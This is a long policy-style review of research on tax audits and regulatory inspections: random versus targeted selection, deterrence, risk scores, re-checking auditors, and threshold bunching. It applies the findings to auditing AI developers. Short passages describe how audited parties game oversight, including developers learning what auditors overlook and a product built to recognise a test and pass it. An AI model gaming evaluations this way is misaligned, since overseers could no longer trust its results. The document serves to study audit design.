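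People may also think that a second audit is unlikely to follow soon after the first. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought another shell was unlikely to land in the same place. Laboratory experiments with students have found the effect, but Advani and colleagues note that a similar experiment with real taxpayers did not.

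### Warning letters and stated audit rates

The Danish experiment tested both audits and the threat of audits. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) used a stratified, representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately did not audit the other half. The next year, it randomly chose people from both halves and sent them letters threatening an audit.

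The audits found little evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the tax authority. In the 2010 working paper, Kleven and colleagues put the evasion rate at 0.3% for this income and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, which implies that people evaded tax on about 2% of the total.

Past audits and letters both raised self-reported income, and neither affected income reported by third parties. This fits the economic model, because a Dane who leaves out wages that an employer has already reported is almost certain to get caught, so the threat of an audit adds very little deterrence.

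The letters worked better when they stated a higher audit probability. Recipients had not been audited again, so they were responding to what the letter said about future audits. This is good evidence for the assumption, common to the models of auditing, that people respond to the chance of an audit as well as to the experience of one. It also supports announcing the audit rate in advance, although a rate in an official report might have less effect because it is a less vivid warning than a letter to one person about their next return.

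The Danish authority had to leave half of its sample unaudited, including people whose audits might have brought in a lot of money. Advani and colleagues think this is why the experiment could follow people for only one year, since tax authorities are unwilling to postpone valuable audits for longer.

### How long the effect lasts

British records cover a much longer period. Between the tax years 1998/99 and 2008/09, HMRC randomly selected more than 53,000 people for audit from those who file their own income tax returns. These filers make up about a third of British taxpayers and include self-employed people, landlords, company directors and people with high incomes. HMRC did not tell the people it selected whether their audit was random or targeted.

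Of the completed audits, 36% found unpaid tax. The average audit, including those that found nothing, uncovered £826. According to Advani and colleagues, it also led to another £1,230 in reported tax over the next five years, about 1.5 times the amount uncovered. They report that DeBacker and colleagues (2018) obtained a very similar ratio from random audits in the United States, although the IRS had told those taxpayers that their selection was random. In the 2023 journal version, Advani and colleagues attribute 60–65% of an audit's revenue to changes in later reporting.

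The effect peaked two years after the audited tax year, because many people had filed their next return before the audit began. It then faded to nearly zero by the eighth year.

The increase in reported income after an audit faded at different speeds for different kinds of income. Six years after the peak, about 80% of the original increase in reported pension income remained. For self-employment income and dividends, the increase had almost disappeared after three years. Advani and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tax office learned from the audits. If an audit shows that a retired person receives a pension of £9,000, a return that lists £6,000 the following year will stand out. A plumber's income changes from year to year, so the audited figure soon becomes a poor guide to what later returns should show.

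If this explanation is right, the effect of an audit should fade faster for less stable income. The effect should fade at about the same speed for every kind of income if people were just more afraid of another audit, and not at all if they had come to expect higher penalties.

The evidence that audits' effects fade at different speeds for different kinds of income is only suggestive, because the estimates for each kind are imprecise. Advani and colleagues also compared pairs of income sources received by the same people, and the effect faded faster for the less stable source in eight of ten pairs. They calculate a 5.5% probability of a result at least this strong if stability made no difference.

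An auditor of AI developers would also gain a record to compare with later reports. A record of who can access a model's weights might stay useful for years, but a measurement of how well a model can hack could be out of date as soon as the company released its next model.

### Careless mistakes and deliberate ones

Norway's tax office prefills most of each tax return with information from employers, banks and others. Taxpayers can add items under the heading "Other deductions", such as the cost of a home office. From 2009 to 2011, the office audited every claim above 50,000 kroner under this heading and a random sample of about 10% of claims between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner. Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, compared 3,476 people from the random sample with 26,775 people the office did not audit.

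About 36% of the audited people had claimed too much. The year after the audit, this group claimed an average of 2,876 kroner less than the comparison group's trend would predict, or 12% of the average claim in the audited year. By the fifth year the drop was 5%. People whose claims the office had approved showed no clear change. In the 2023 journal version, *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, the improvement among noncompliant people lasts six years.

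Fines can't explain much of the audits' effect, because the tax office fined only 1.5% of the people whose claims it rejected. The others just paid the tax they owed.

Hebous and colleagues argue that many people had misunderstood the rules and learned them from the audit. People with rejected claims were younger on average than those with approved claims, and tended to claim less in other years. Self-employed people usually have more opportunities to evade tax, but they made up only 14% of those with rejected claims, compared with 25% of those with approved claims. However, the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of learning the rules from the effects of discomfort at getting caught or fear that the office would fine a second offence.

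The improvement also seemed limited to the audited line of the tax return. Hebous and colleagues found no sign that people reported more gross income after an audit of their deductions. An audit of one kind of safety claim might likewise do little to make a developer's other claims more accurate.

Danish auditors recorded how willing each person seemed to follow the rules, which helps to separate ignorance from dishonesty. In *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, Christiansen (2024) used these assessments to study more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed people between 2006 and 2017, comparing audited people with others whose audits came later. Among people who had made honest mistakes, the extra tax paid over five years came to 340% of the amount the audit had uncovered. Deliberate evaders' tax payments rose at first by 38% of the amount uncovered, which Christiansen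 attributes to rules that let people defer some tax, but the increase did not last.

These percentages depend on how much each audit uncovered, so a large percentage of a small correction may be little money. The categories also rest on auditors' judgement. An auditor might regard a cooperative person as merely careless, and cooperative people may be more likely to follow advice whatever caused the original error. Even so, the very large difference between the two groups makes learning a more convincing explanation for the Norwegian results.

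Christiansen estimates that a tax office could raise 87% more revenue by auditing the people whose later payments would rise most, rather than those from whom the audit itself would recover most. But the office would then spend more of its time on fairly honest people and less on cheats, which the public might consider unfair. Personal letters explaining common mistakes might achieve much of the same improvement in later payments at a lower cost.

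For safety claims, the same policy would send auditors to companies with faulty grading scripts rather than to companies that lie. That could be a good use of their time if honest errors are common, but detecting deceit would need a separate programme.

### After a clean audit

Most random audits find no unpaid tax, so a random programme could do harm if being cleared made people less honest. Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Taxpayer Audits*, compared audited taxpayers in Britain with randomly selected unaudited ones. They found that people cleared by an audit complied less afterwards, while those whose audits had found errors complied more.

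Advani and colleagues explain a weakness in this comparison. HMRC chose people to audit at random, but passing the audit was not random. The people who passed may therefore differ from the unaudited group, which includes people who would have failed. Suppose that reported tax normally grows by 2% a year among people who would pass and by 4% among all taxpayers. The people who passed will then seem to become less compliant even if the audit has no effect on them.

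Advani and colleagues instead compared people who had passed an audit with people who would pass one in a later year. They found no change in reporting after a clean audit. People whose audits had found errors were still 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to report higher tax four years later than in the year before the audit, whether or not they had received a penalty. Their sample was also much larger than that of Gemmell and Ratto, who studied audits from a single year.

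Evidence from other countries mostly agrees with the newer British result. Pagani, Mazzolini and Santoro studied non-random audits in Italy in *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* and found no increase in compliance when the tax authority assessed no additional income. In Norway, Hebous and colleagues compared cleared people with the whole unaudited group, as Gemmell and Ratto had done, but their main estimates also show no response to a clean audit.

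However, when Hebous and colleagues matched audited people with similar unaudited ones, people cleared by their audits claimed somewhat higher deductions in all six later years. Only the sixth-year difference approached the usual standard of statistical significance. Beer and colleagues also mention earlier research that found lower compliance after audits that detected nothing.

Even if the average response to a clean audit is zero, some evaders could still respond by reporting less tax. People with clean audits include honest taxpayers, who have no reason to report more, and evaders whom the auditor missed. If 5% of them are evaders who then report 10% less tax, and everyone initially reported the same amount, the average falls by only 0.5%, which even a large study could easily miss. An auditor with a weak method will clear more of these evaders. The risk of encouraging evasion could therefore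 be greater for audits of dangerous AI abilities, where the chance of detection may be low, than for audits of ordinary tax returns.

### Finding unpaid tax without collecting it

From 2013 to 2015, Pakistan selected most of its national tax audits at random because of a lawsuit. In 2012 its tax authority, the Federal Board of Revenue, had selected audits by confidential risk criteria, which taxpayers challenged in court as possibly discriminatory. The board could not use the criteria while the case was pending, so it drew audits in public computer ballots instead. Local offices could add cases only in exceptional circumstances.

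Best and colleagues studied audits of value added tax (VAT). A firm charges VAT on its sales and hands it over to the government after deducting the VAT it has paid on its purchases. The board drew 4,926 firms by ballot in 2013 and audited 3,482 of them, and in 2014 it drew 12,447 and audited 3,612. The researchers left out the 2015 ballot because the board had excluded some types of firm from it, and the researchers could not identify those firms in their data.

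The 2013 audits found unpaid tax at 28% of firms, and those firms had evaded about 40% of what they owed. Among the largest quarter of firms, about 6% of the tax due was unpaid, compared with more than half in each of the three groups of smaller firms.

Firms file VAT returns every month, so Best and colleagues could look for immediate and delayed responses. They examined more than ten outcomes, including sales, purchases and tax due, up to June 2018. Audited and unaudited firms showed the same trends before and after the ballots. Even firms whose audits had found unpaid tax did not change their behaviour.

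The board had announced the audit rate before each ballot, so the firms already knew how likely an audit was. They could still learn from an audit how well it detected misreporting and what happened after detection. At the time of the audit, firms gave up less than 2% of the amount found, either by paying it or by forgoing refunds they had claimed. They could dispute the rest in proceedings that often lasted for years. *A Bird in the Hand*, a later version of the paper, reports that 22% was recovered, which presumably includes money collected after the audits had ended.

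Weak collection has a strong effect in the deterrence formula. If *r* is the probability that the authority actually collects after detecting a lie, and an evader who escapes collection keeps the whole gain, lying does not pay when

*a × d × r ≥ g / (g + F).*

With a penalty of three times the gain, the right-hand side is 25%. If *r* is 22%, the chance of detection would have to be at least 114%, which is impossible. Even if the board audited every firm with a perfect method, it would not deter anyone facing a penalty that small.

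Best and colleagues offer a second explanation based on paper trails. When a firm sells to another registered firm, the buyer's records make the sale hard to hide, but a cash sale to a consumer may leave no record. A firm might expect a 90% chance of getting caught if it hides a sale to a registered firm, but only a 2% chance if it hides a cash sale. If an audit raises its estimate for cash sales to 5%, the firm still gains by hiding them. In support of this explanation, auditors detected less unpaid tax at firms that made more of their sales to final customers.

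Paper trails cannot explain the whole result. Third parties report only some income in Denmark too, yet Danes reported more of the rest after an audit. Weak collection explains the difference more convincingly, and *Tax Audits as Signals* (Pakistan Institute of Development Economics, 2025) likewise treats an audit as a signal about the state's capacity. But nobody randomly varied how much the board collected, so the evidence is indirect. Many of the Pakistani firms may also have been deliberate evaders, and Christiansen found that deliberate evaders did not respond to audits even in Denmark.

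The board later returned to targeted audits, this time under a public rule that showed some firms they were more likely to be audited and others that they were less likely. In slides from 2022, Best and colleagues report that neither group changed its behaviour. If firms expect to keep most of what they evade, telling them how the authority selects its targets neither deters them nor helps them cheat.

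This is a weak test of publishing a targeting rule, though. In the first round under the new rule, the board assigned 8,935 audits and carried out only 884. In the second, it carried out 852 of 8,785. A firm that met the criteria and knew these numbers could reasonably have expected to avoid an audit. A public rule might have a much larger effect where the authority completes its audits and collects the unpaid tax it finds, either by deterring the firms the rule covers or by showing other firms that they are safe from audit.

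For AI developers, the equivalent of collecting unpaid tax would be making the company pay a penalty, correct its system card or add the missing safeguards. Audits would do little to deter a developer that can dispute a finding until its next model replaces the one audited.

### From one audited taxpayer to everyone else

The experiments support specific deterrence under fairly narrow conditions. Taxpayers comply more after an audit finds an error, particularly a careless one, but the improvement fades over several years. There is much weaker evidence that audits change the behaviour of deliberate cheats, and an audit that finds nothing rarely makes people more compliant.

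General deterrence is harder to detect because the unaudited people in these experiments also know that the tax office might audit them. If this threat stopped everyone from cheating, random audits would find nothing, audited and unaudited people would keep reporting alike, and a researcher would measure an effect of zero. The office might then abolish its audits, and people would start cheating.

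In Britain, HMRC's random audits reached 0.04% of the population each year, and its targeted audits reached 2.8%. Unaudited people in the study of random audits could still receive a targeted audit, so the results show how one more audit affected the person who received it, not what would happen if HMRC stopped random audits or doubled their number.

Unaudited people may also hear about an audit from a colleague or an accountant and become more careful. The difference between audited and unaudited people would then understate the total effect of audits. Advani and colleagues list this as a question for further research.

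Measuring general deterrence requires changing the chance of an audit for people who have not had one. The Danish letters and Pakistan's rule change both did this, with opposite results. The strength of enforcement may explain the difference, but the Danish experiment covered individuals' income tax and the Pakistani one covered firms' VAT.

These findings are harder to apply to large organisations, because the European experiments mostly involved individuals and small businesses, many of whom did not fully understand the rules. An AI company with its own lawyers would learn less from an audit about what the law requires, but it may still learn a great deal about flaws in its own tests. The results from Norway and Denmark suggest that an audit could correct such flaws for some time.

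Pakistan's programme included large firms, and they responded no more than small ones. Auditors had found relatively little evasion among the large firms, so there was less to correct. The audits may also have missed more elaborate schemes, because the usual team had two members and carried out routine checks. Either could explain the lack of response, and the data are not enough to tell which is right.

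A typical Pakistani firm could expect an audit about once in twenty years, so it could learn something new from each one. Under the Illinois act, a large AI developer will have an audit every year. After the first few, it will know its auditor's methods well, and another routine audit may not change its view of what it can get away with.

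## Targeted audits in operation, and trials against random ones

Tax offices choose most audits because something about a return looks wrong. They expect these audits to find more unpaid tax than random ones would, and evidence from Norway and the United States supports this. Pollution inspectors in India also did better when they used their own judgement than when they followed a random list. But Pakistan lost money on its average targeted audit, and an office that never audits at random learns nothing about the taxpayers it doesn't target.

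### How a tax office builds a risk score

Norway's tax office gives a risk score to people who claim large deductions. Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, describe how the office built and used it:

1. The office identified about 300,000 people who had claimed more than a certain secret amount on one or two of 29 kinds of deduction.
2. It drew a stratified random sample of 15,000 of them and audited those deductions.
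3. It recorded whether the auditor had rejected anything, along with about 50 characteristics of each person, including details of current and earlier tax returns.
4. It used machine learning to find combinations of characteristics that predicted a rejected claim, and held back some of the records to test the predictions.
5. The next year, it used the resulting formula to score everyone with large deductions. A higher score meant a higher chance that an auditor would reject something.
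6. It set a cut-off according to how many audits it had the staff to do, and audited everyone above it, about 6,500 people.

Norwegians could not easily keep their scores below the cut-off, because the formula was complicated and the cut-off depended on the office's capacity. A published size threshold is much easier to avoid.

### What targeted audits cannot teach a score

The random sample in step 2 is expensive, so an office with decades of past audits might prefer to train its score on those. But past audits cover only people whom somebody had a reason to audit. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues call this the selective labels problem in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*.

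Suppose an office oversees 1,000 restaurants and 1,000 online shops. Its inspectors believe that restaurants cheat more, so they audit 200 restaurants a year and no shops. They find unpaid tax at 30% of the restaurants they audit. A score trained on these audits may predict well which restaurants cheat, but the audits provide no evidence about shops. If half of the shops start hiding sales, the audits will still find unpaid tax at 30% of the audited restaurants, the score will still look accurate, and the office will have no reason to look elsewhere. Auditing 20 online shops at random would find about ten that hide sales.

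Past audits can also make a group look worse than it is. Suppose inspectors audit a few online shops, but only after a tip-off from a former employee, and 80% of those audits find unpaid tax. If the data doesn't record the tip-offs, every online shop will get a risk score of 80%, and the office will send auditors to many honest ones. Pomeranz, Marshall and Castellon (2014), in *Randomized Tax Enforcement Messages*, warn that past audits can mislead an office about who is risky because the firms it audited differ from those it didn't.

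A random sample avoids both mistakes, since every taxpayer has a known chance of selection whatever the inspectors believe. But it has to be fairly large to reveal something rare. If one taxpayer in 200 uses a new evasion scheme, a random sample of 100 has a 39% chance of including at least one user of the scheme, and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. Even the larger sample would contain only about three cases, which is too few to train a score on but could be enough to make the office investigate.

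The IRS uses random audits to train its main risk score, which it then uses to select some of its targeted audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agency draws a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year and examines each one almost line by line. The agency also uses the results to estimate how much tax Americans fail to pay. Targeted audits cover narrower issues, and the IRS does not train the score on their results. The random sample has been shrinking, and critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers.

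Pomeranz and colleagues propose a cheaper substitute and illustrate it with an experiment covering 445,000 firms in Chile. The tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen firms saying they were under special scrutiny, then compared their tax payments with those of firms that got no letter. An office can use the results to build a score that predicts which kinds of firm will pay more when they think they are being watched. However, a firm that is confident its evasion is undetectable may ignore the letter, so the score could miss some of the worst offenders.

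Battaglini and colleagues used tax returns and past audits of Italian sole proprietors instead of random audits or letters, with a method designed to account for how inspectors had chosen their cases. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. Records from targeted audits can therefore improve a score substantially, at least for the kinds of taxpayer that inspectors already visit.

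### Choosing audits for revenue and measurement at once

The IRS runs separate random and targeted audit programmes, and Henderson and colleagues asked whether a single programme could do both jobs. They treated the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. In each simulated year, they used a selection method to pick 600 of more than 10,000 returns, with the results available a year later. Because the IRS had audited all of these returns, the researchers also knew what each method would have missed.

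Their method, adaptive bin sampling, is a kind of stratified sampling. A program predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find and groups returns with similar predictions. The tax office then draws returns at random, giving groups with higher predictions better odds. To estimate total noncompliance, it weights the results as in any stratified sample.

The table compares this method with simpler ones. Bias is the average percentage error in the estimate of how much people misreport. Spread is the standard deviation of that estimate across repeated simulations.

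| How the audits were chosen | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted yield | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted yield, with about 10% at random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
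| Adaptive bin sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Pure targeting found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection and audited fewer honest people. The other methods that used predictions found nearly as much, and the differences among them are small enough that they could be due to chance. A tax office can therefore give every return some chance of an audit without losing much revenue.

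Measurement is harder. Adaptive bin sampling gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate could easily be off by a quarter or more. Combining bias and spread into one typical error (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives about 31% or 25% for adaptive bin sampling, depending on the setting, 19% for pure targeting and 15% for random selection. The method that chose a tenth of its audits at random and used a statistical model to estimate the rest had the lowest error, about 10%.

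Henderson and colleagues still consider biased methods unacceptable for many public uses. Researchers can measure the bias in a simulation because they know the true figure, but a real tax office doesn't have that figure. A model that was off by 6% in these years might be off by 30% after taxpayers change their habits. An auditor who wants a figure the public can trust may therefore accept a noisier estimate or pay for a larger random sample.

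Pure targeting did well even though an office that relies on it can miss problems in the returns it never audits. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the predictions were rough enough to send auditors to many ordinary returns anyway, and that the mix of returns changed from year to year. Every method began with two years of purely random audits, so the simulation does not show how pure targeting would perform in an office that had never drawn a random sample. It also does not show how pure targeting would perform against taxpayers who adapt to it.

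### Norway's audits on either side of a cut-off

Simulations like this one leave out how people behave after an audit. The Norwegian cut-off lets researchers measure this for targeted audits. People with scores just above the cut-off are almost the same as people just below it, but the office audits only one of the two groups. If their later tax returns differ, the audit is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

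Auditors cut the deductions of 63.0% of people just above the line, compared with 20.4% in the earlier random sample. After adjusting for deductions that some people in the comparison groups lost because of other checks, Løyland and colleagues find that a targeted audit removed an average of 27,341 kroner in deductions, about six times the average of 4,531 kroner for a random audit.

Targeted audits reduced the next year's claims by 10,858 kroner among people just above the cutoff for a targeted audit, while random audits reduced them by 2,135 kroner. But people whose claims the auditors had cut lowered their next claims by a similar share of the rejected amount in both groups (45% and 47%). In this population, targeted audits changed behaviour more because they found more to correct.

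They also brought in many times what they cost. Each audit cost the office about 1,330 kroner. At Norway's 23% tax rate on this kind of income, a random audit brought in about 1,040 kroner immediately and another 960 over the next two years, so it covered its cost only because people changed their behaviour. Løyland and colleagues predict that an audit of someone with a score of 0.8 would bring in 5,709 kroner over the same period, compared with 2,131 at a score of 0.4 and 512 at 0.2.

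The break-even point therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.4, while the office's cut-off was 0.82 or higher. Løyland and colleagues conclude that the office should do many more of these audits if its aim is revenue net of its own costs. They leave out the time an audit takes from the taxpayer and the worry it causes. The office could not have found the break-even point from its targeted audits alone, because those never reached anyone with a score as low as 0.4.

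### Firms in Finland and Rwanda

When researchers cannot see the risk scores, they have to find unaudited firms that resemble the audited ones. In *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?*, Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues (2024) paired Finnish firms whose finances had developed similarly before the audit. Audited firms reported 12% more profit than their matches afterwards, and the difference lasted all five years of the study. The average audit uncovered €24,000 and led to another €9,000 in tax over those five years.

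The later revenue was 38% of what the audit found, compared with about 150% in the British random audits. The two figures cover different taxpayers and taxes, and the lower ratio doesn't count against targeting if the reason is that the initial audit found much more money.

Audits also made bankruptcy 39% more likely, from a base of 4.6% among the matched firms. The whole increase came from firms that had broken the rules. Harju and colleagues count this as a possible benefit, since business may move from cheats to honest competitors.

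Matching works only if the researchers know about everything that influenced the choice of firms. Suppose the tax office audited a firm because it heard that the firm had stopped paying its suppliers. That firm might have gone bankrupt even without an audit, so a matched firm that paid its suppliers on time would be a poor guide to what would have happened. Harju and colleagues show that the two groups had similar trends for four years before the audit, which makes large errors less likely but cannot rule out recent warning signs. Their method also drops the largest firms, because these are audited so often that they have no unaudited matches. Large AI developers in Illinois will also lack unaudited matches.

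*Do Tax Audits Have a Dynamic Impact?* (Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues, 2021) used the Rwandan tax authority's risk criteria, and the weight it gave to each, to match companies audited in 2015 with unaudited ones. Comprehensive audits, in which officials met the company and inspected its books across several taxes, raised the taxable income it later reported by 28.5%. Narrow audits, usually done from a desk and limited to a single item, had no clear effect in the first year and then lowered reported income by 23.5%.

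Kotsogiannis and colleagues suggest that a narrow audit shows a company how little the authority knows. A company with hidden cash sales may conclude that those sales will go undetected if the auditor asks only about a VAT refund. The researchers cite American research that found a similar pattern among self-employed people, whose reported tax rose by about 40% after comprehensive audits and fell by 7–8% after desk audits.

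Norway's audits were also narrow and done from a desk, yet they improved compliance. One likely reason for the difference is that the Norwegian office usually contacted people only when it had a problem with their claims. Most people who passed never knew about the audit, so they could not learn what the auditor had overlooked. Another possibility is that the Rwandan authority chose narrow audits for companies that were already heading for lower profits, and matching may not fully correct for this.

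An AI developer always knows about its audit, so a narrow one could teach it what the auditor overlooks.

### Targeting that loses money

A targeted programme can be worse than no programme at all, as Pakistan's income tax audits were. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2026) used data from years of random audits to predict how each taxpayer would respond to an audit. They then applied the predictions to later years, when the tax authority chose some or all of its audits. The audits it chose lost almost 173,000 rupees (about $1,700) each after costs. They estimate that their own selection rule would have gained 285,000 rupees (about $2,800) per audit.

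A conference poster by Lacoste and Farooq gives the rule. Leaving out a term for the burden on the taxpayer, it ranks people by

*(revenue from the audit + change in later revenue) / cost of the audit.*

Suppose an audit of a large trader would recover 500,000 rupees but cost 400,000 in staff time and lead the trader to report 200,000 less in later years. An audit of a small clinic would recover only 100,000, cost 50,000 and raise later payments by 100,000. An office that considers only immediate recovery will audit the trader and lose 100,000 rupees overall. Under the rule, it would audit the clinic first and gain 150,000.

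This conflict seems to exist in Pakistan. Lacoste and Farooq find that audits that recover a lot immediately tend to add less to later revenue, and they report evidence that people move into the informal economy after an audit uncovers a lot of evasion. In 2016, the first year of targeted audits, the tax authority raised $0.21 for every dollar it spent, while the rule would have raised $3.59.

The higher figures are predictions, since no tax office has tried the rule. They also depend partly on changes in later behaviour, which the random audits of Pakistani VAT did not produce on average. Both results can be right if some taxpayers comply more after an audit and others less, or if people react differently to income tax audits. Lacoste and Farooq compare the authority's targeting with better targeting, so their headline figures do not show that random audits would have raised more money than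 the authority's own.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Senegal's tax authority in which inspectors chose half of the year's audits and a simple, transparent risk score chose the other half. Compared with the inspectors' choices, the audits chosen by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion and gave worse value for money. They also did not reduce corruption.

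Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning score would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They attribute this to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. An inspector may know, for example, that a firm has just opened a second warehouse, information that a score based only on the firm's tax return would lack. Even less data is available for AI auditing, so the first risk scores may well do worse than an experienced person reading the same system card.

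### Inspectors' judgement against a lottery in Gujarat

An experiment with factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to comparing human judgement with random selection, which neither Senegal's experiment nor Pakistan's records do. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants. The regulator still chose its usual inspections but had to assign the extra ones at random.

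Doubling the inspections made the plants only slightly more compliant. The random visits also found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits.

The experiment added inspections and chose the extra ones differently. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model in which the regulator sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator's information was poor. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

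The threefold advantage depends on the model, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment. Those visits were added to a programme that already reached the worst plants, so random inspections might achieve more where nobody has been inspecting.

Gujarat's regulator had dealt with the same plants for years and could use what it had learned about them. A new AI regulator will have no such history, so its early guesses about which safety claims are false may be little better than chance. Its judgement could improve quickly if it tracks which guesses turn out to be right.

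### Random checks on the auditors

In an earlier study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and the same colleagues tested a way to keep private auditors honest. Under Gujarat's existing rules, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as large AI developers will choose their auditors under the Illinois act. The study found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

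The trial covered 473 plants and put 233 of them under a new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds and publishes impact evaluations. For these plants, the researchers

- assigned each plant an auditor at random
- paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool
- had independent agencies repeat a random selection of the measurements
- paid auditors a bonus for accurate reports in the second year.

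Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and gave far fewer plants false reports of compliance. The more accurate audits led the plants to reduce their pollution.

The trial introduced these changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. But random re-checks probably work on auditors in particular, because an auditor writes many reports and even a low re-check rate makes repeated lying risky. If an agency re-checks 10% of reports at random and never misses a false one, an auditor who files one false report has a 10% chance of being caught, while one who files 20 has an 88% chance of being caught at least once.

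Re-checks are also useful because a false report of compliance can look just like a true one. A cluster of readings slightly below the limit is suspicious, but once auditors know that the regulator looks for it, they can invent lower numbers. Repeating the measurement at randomly chosen plants can expose a false reading whatever number the auditor reported.

Gujarat's pollution board adopted the main parts of the system in January 2015, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a summary by IGC, the research centre that supported the work. The new guidelines include random assignment of auditors, fees that the plants cannot negotiate and random checks of the auditors' reports. In an AI audit, the equivalent of a repeated measurement would be a second team rerunning a few of the tests that the auditor had approved.

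### Safety inspections in American workplaces

Random inspections had a clearer effect on workplace safety in California. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or business survival.

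These workplaces were in hazardous industries, so the state had already limited its random selection to places where an inspector was likely to find problems. That may be one reason random inspections worked better in California than in Gujarat, although the two programmes also differed in their penalties, their inspectors and the harm they were trying to prevent.

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) combined targeting with a lottery in a similar way. It listed workplaces with high injury rates and, where it could not inspect them all, drew some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery to measure the inspections' effect on injuries. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

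They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries other selection rules would have prevented. If OSHA had inspected the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, it could have prevented about twice as many. Unlike in Pakistan, the regulator could also have done well by going where the problem was largest, since choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

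Drawing at random from a target list suits an auditor who has more suspicious cases than time to inspect them. It wastes few inspections on safe workplaces, and the listed workplaces that were not drawn provide a fair comparison group. But the auditor learns nothing about workplaces that are not on the list.

### What audit records leave out

Most audit programmes do not select whom to audit by lottery or by a sharp cut-off, and have only a record of whom the auditors visited and what they found. This record gives reliable evidence of costs and of the kinds of mistake that occur. The number of confirmed violations is also a minimum for the true total.

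The share of targeted audits that find a violation is a poor guide to how common violations are, as the gap between Norway's targeted and random audits shows. If that share rises from 30% to 40%, the score used to choose targets may have improved, or cheating may have spread. Repeating a small random audit every year would help to distinguish the two explanations, because changes in the score do not affect the random audit's results.

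Changes after an audit are even easier to misread, because unusually high claims tend to fall anyway. Among Norwegians with large deductions who were *not* in the random audit, the average claim fell from about 49,000 kroner in 2013 to 36,000 in 2014. The audits lowered claims by only about another 2,100 kroner.

An auditor can make later analysis much easier by recording why it picked each case, the case's risk score at the time, and which cases it considered but left out. Researchers can then compare cases that narrowly missed selection with those narrowly chosen, as in Norway, or match audited and unaudited cases on the auditor's own criteria, as in Rwanda. An AI auditor could keep the same record for every claim in a system card, including those it accepted without checking.

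## Natural experiments on known triggers and schedules

Firms that can predict an inspection can prepare for it, so the auditor's records overstate their compliance. Researchers have found that some firms stay just below the size that brings closer scrutiny, some move a false figure to a part of the report that is harder to check, and some behave well only on inspection days. A manufacturer can also design a product to recognise a test and pass it.

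Most of this evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an existing rule or calendar lets researchers compare behaviour under strong and weak scrutiny. The exception is a study of Chilean fish markets, in which the researchers varied the inspections at random.

### Staying under a threshold

Spain's tax agency has a Large Taxpayers' Unit that monitors firms reporting more than €6 million in revenue. These firms face more frequent audits and must provide more information. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found an excess of firms just below this threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

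To measure bunching, researchers count the firms in narrow bands of revenue. Larger firms are rarer, so the counts should fall smoothly as revenue rises. They fit a curve to the counts in bands well away from the threshold and use it to estimate how many firms the bands near the threshold would normally contain. The following counts are hypothetical.

| Reported revenue | Expected firms | Actual firms |
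|---|---|---|
| €5.6–5.8 million | 420 | 420 |
| €5.8–6.0 million | 400 | 530 |
| €6.0–6.2 million | 380 | 290 |
| €6.2–6.4 million | 360 | 320 |
| €6.4–6.6 million | 340 | 340 |

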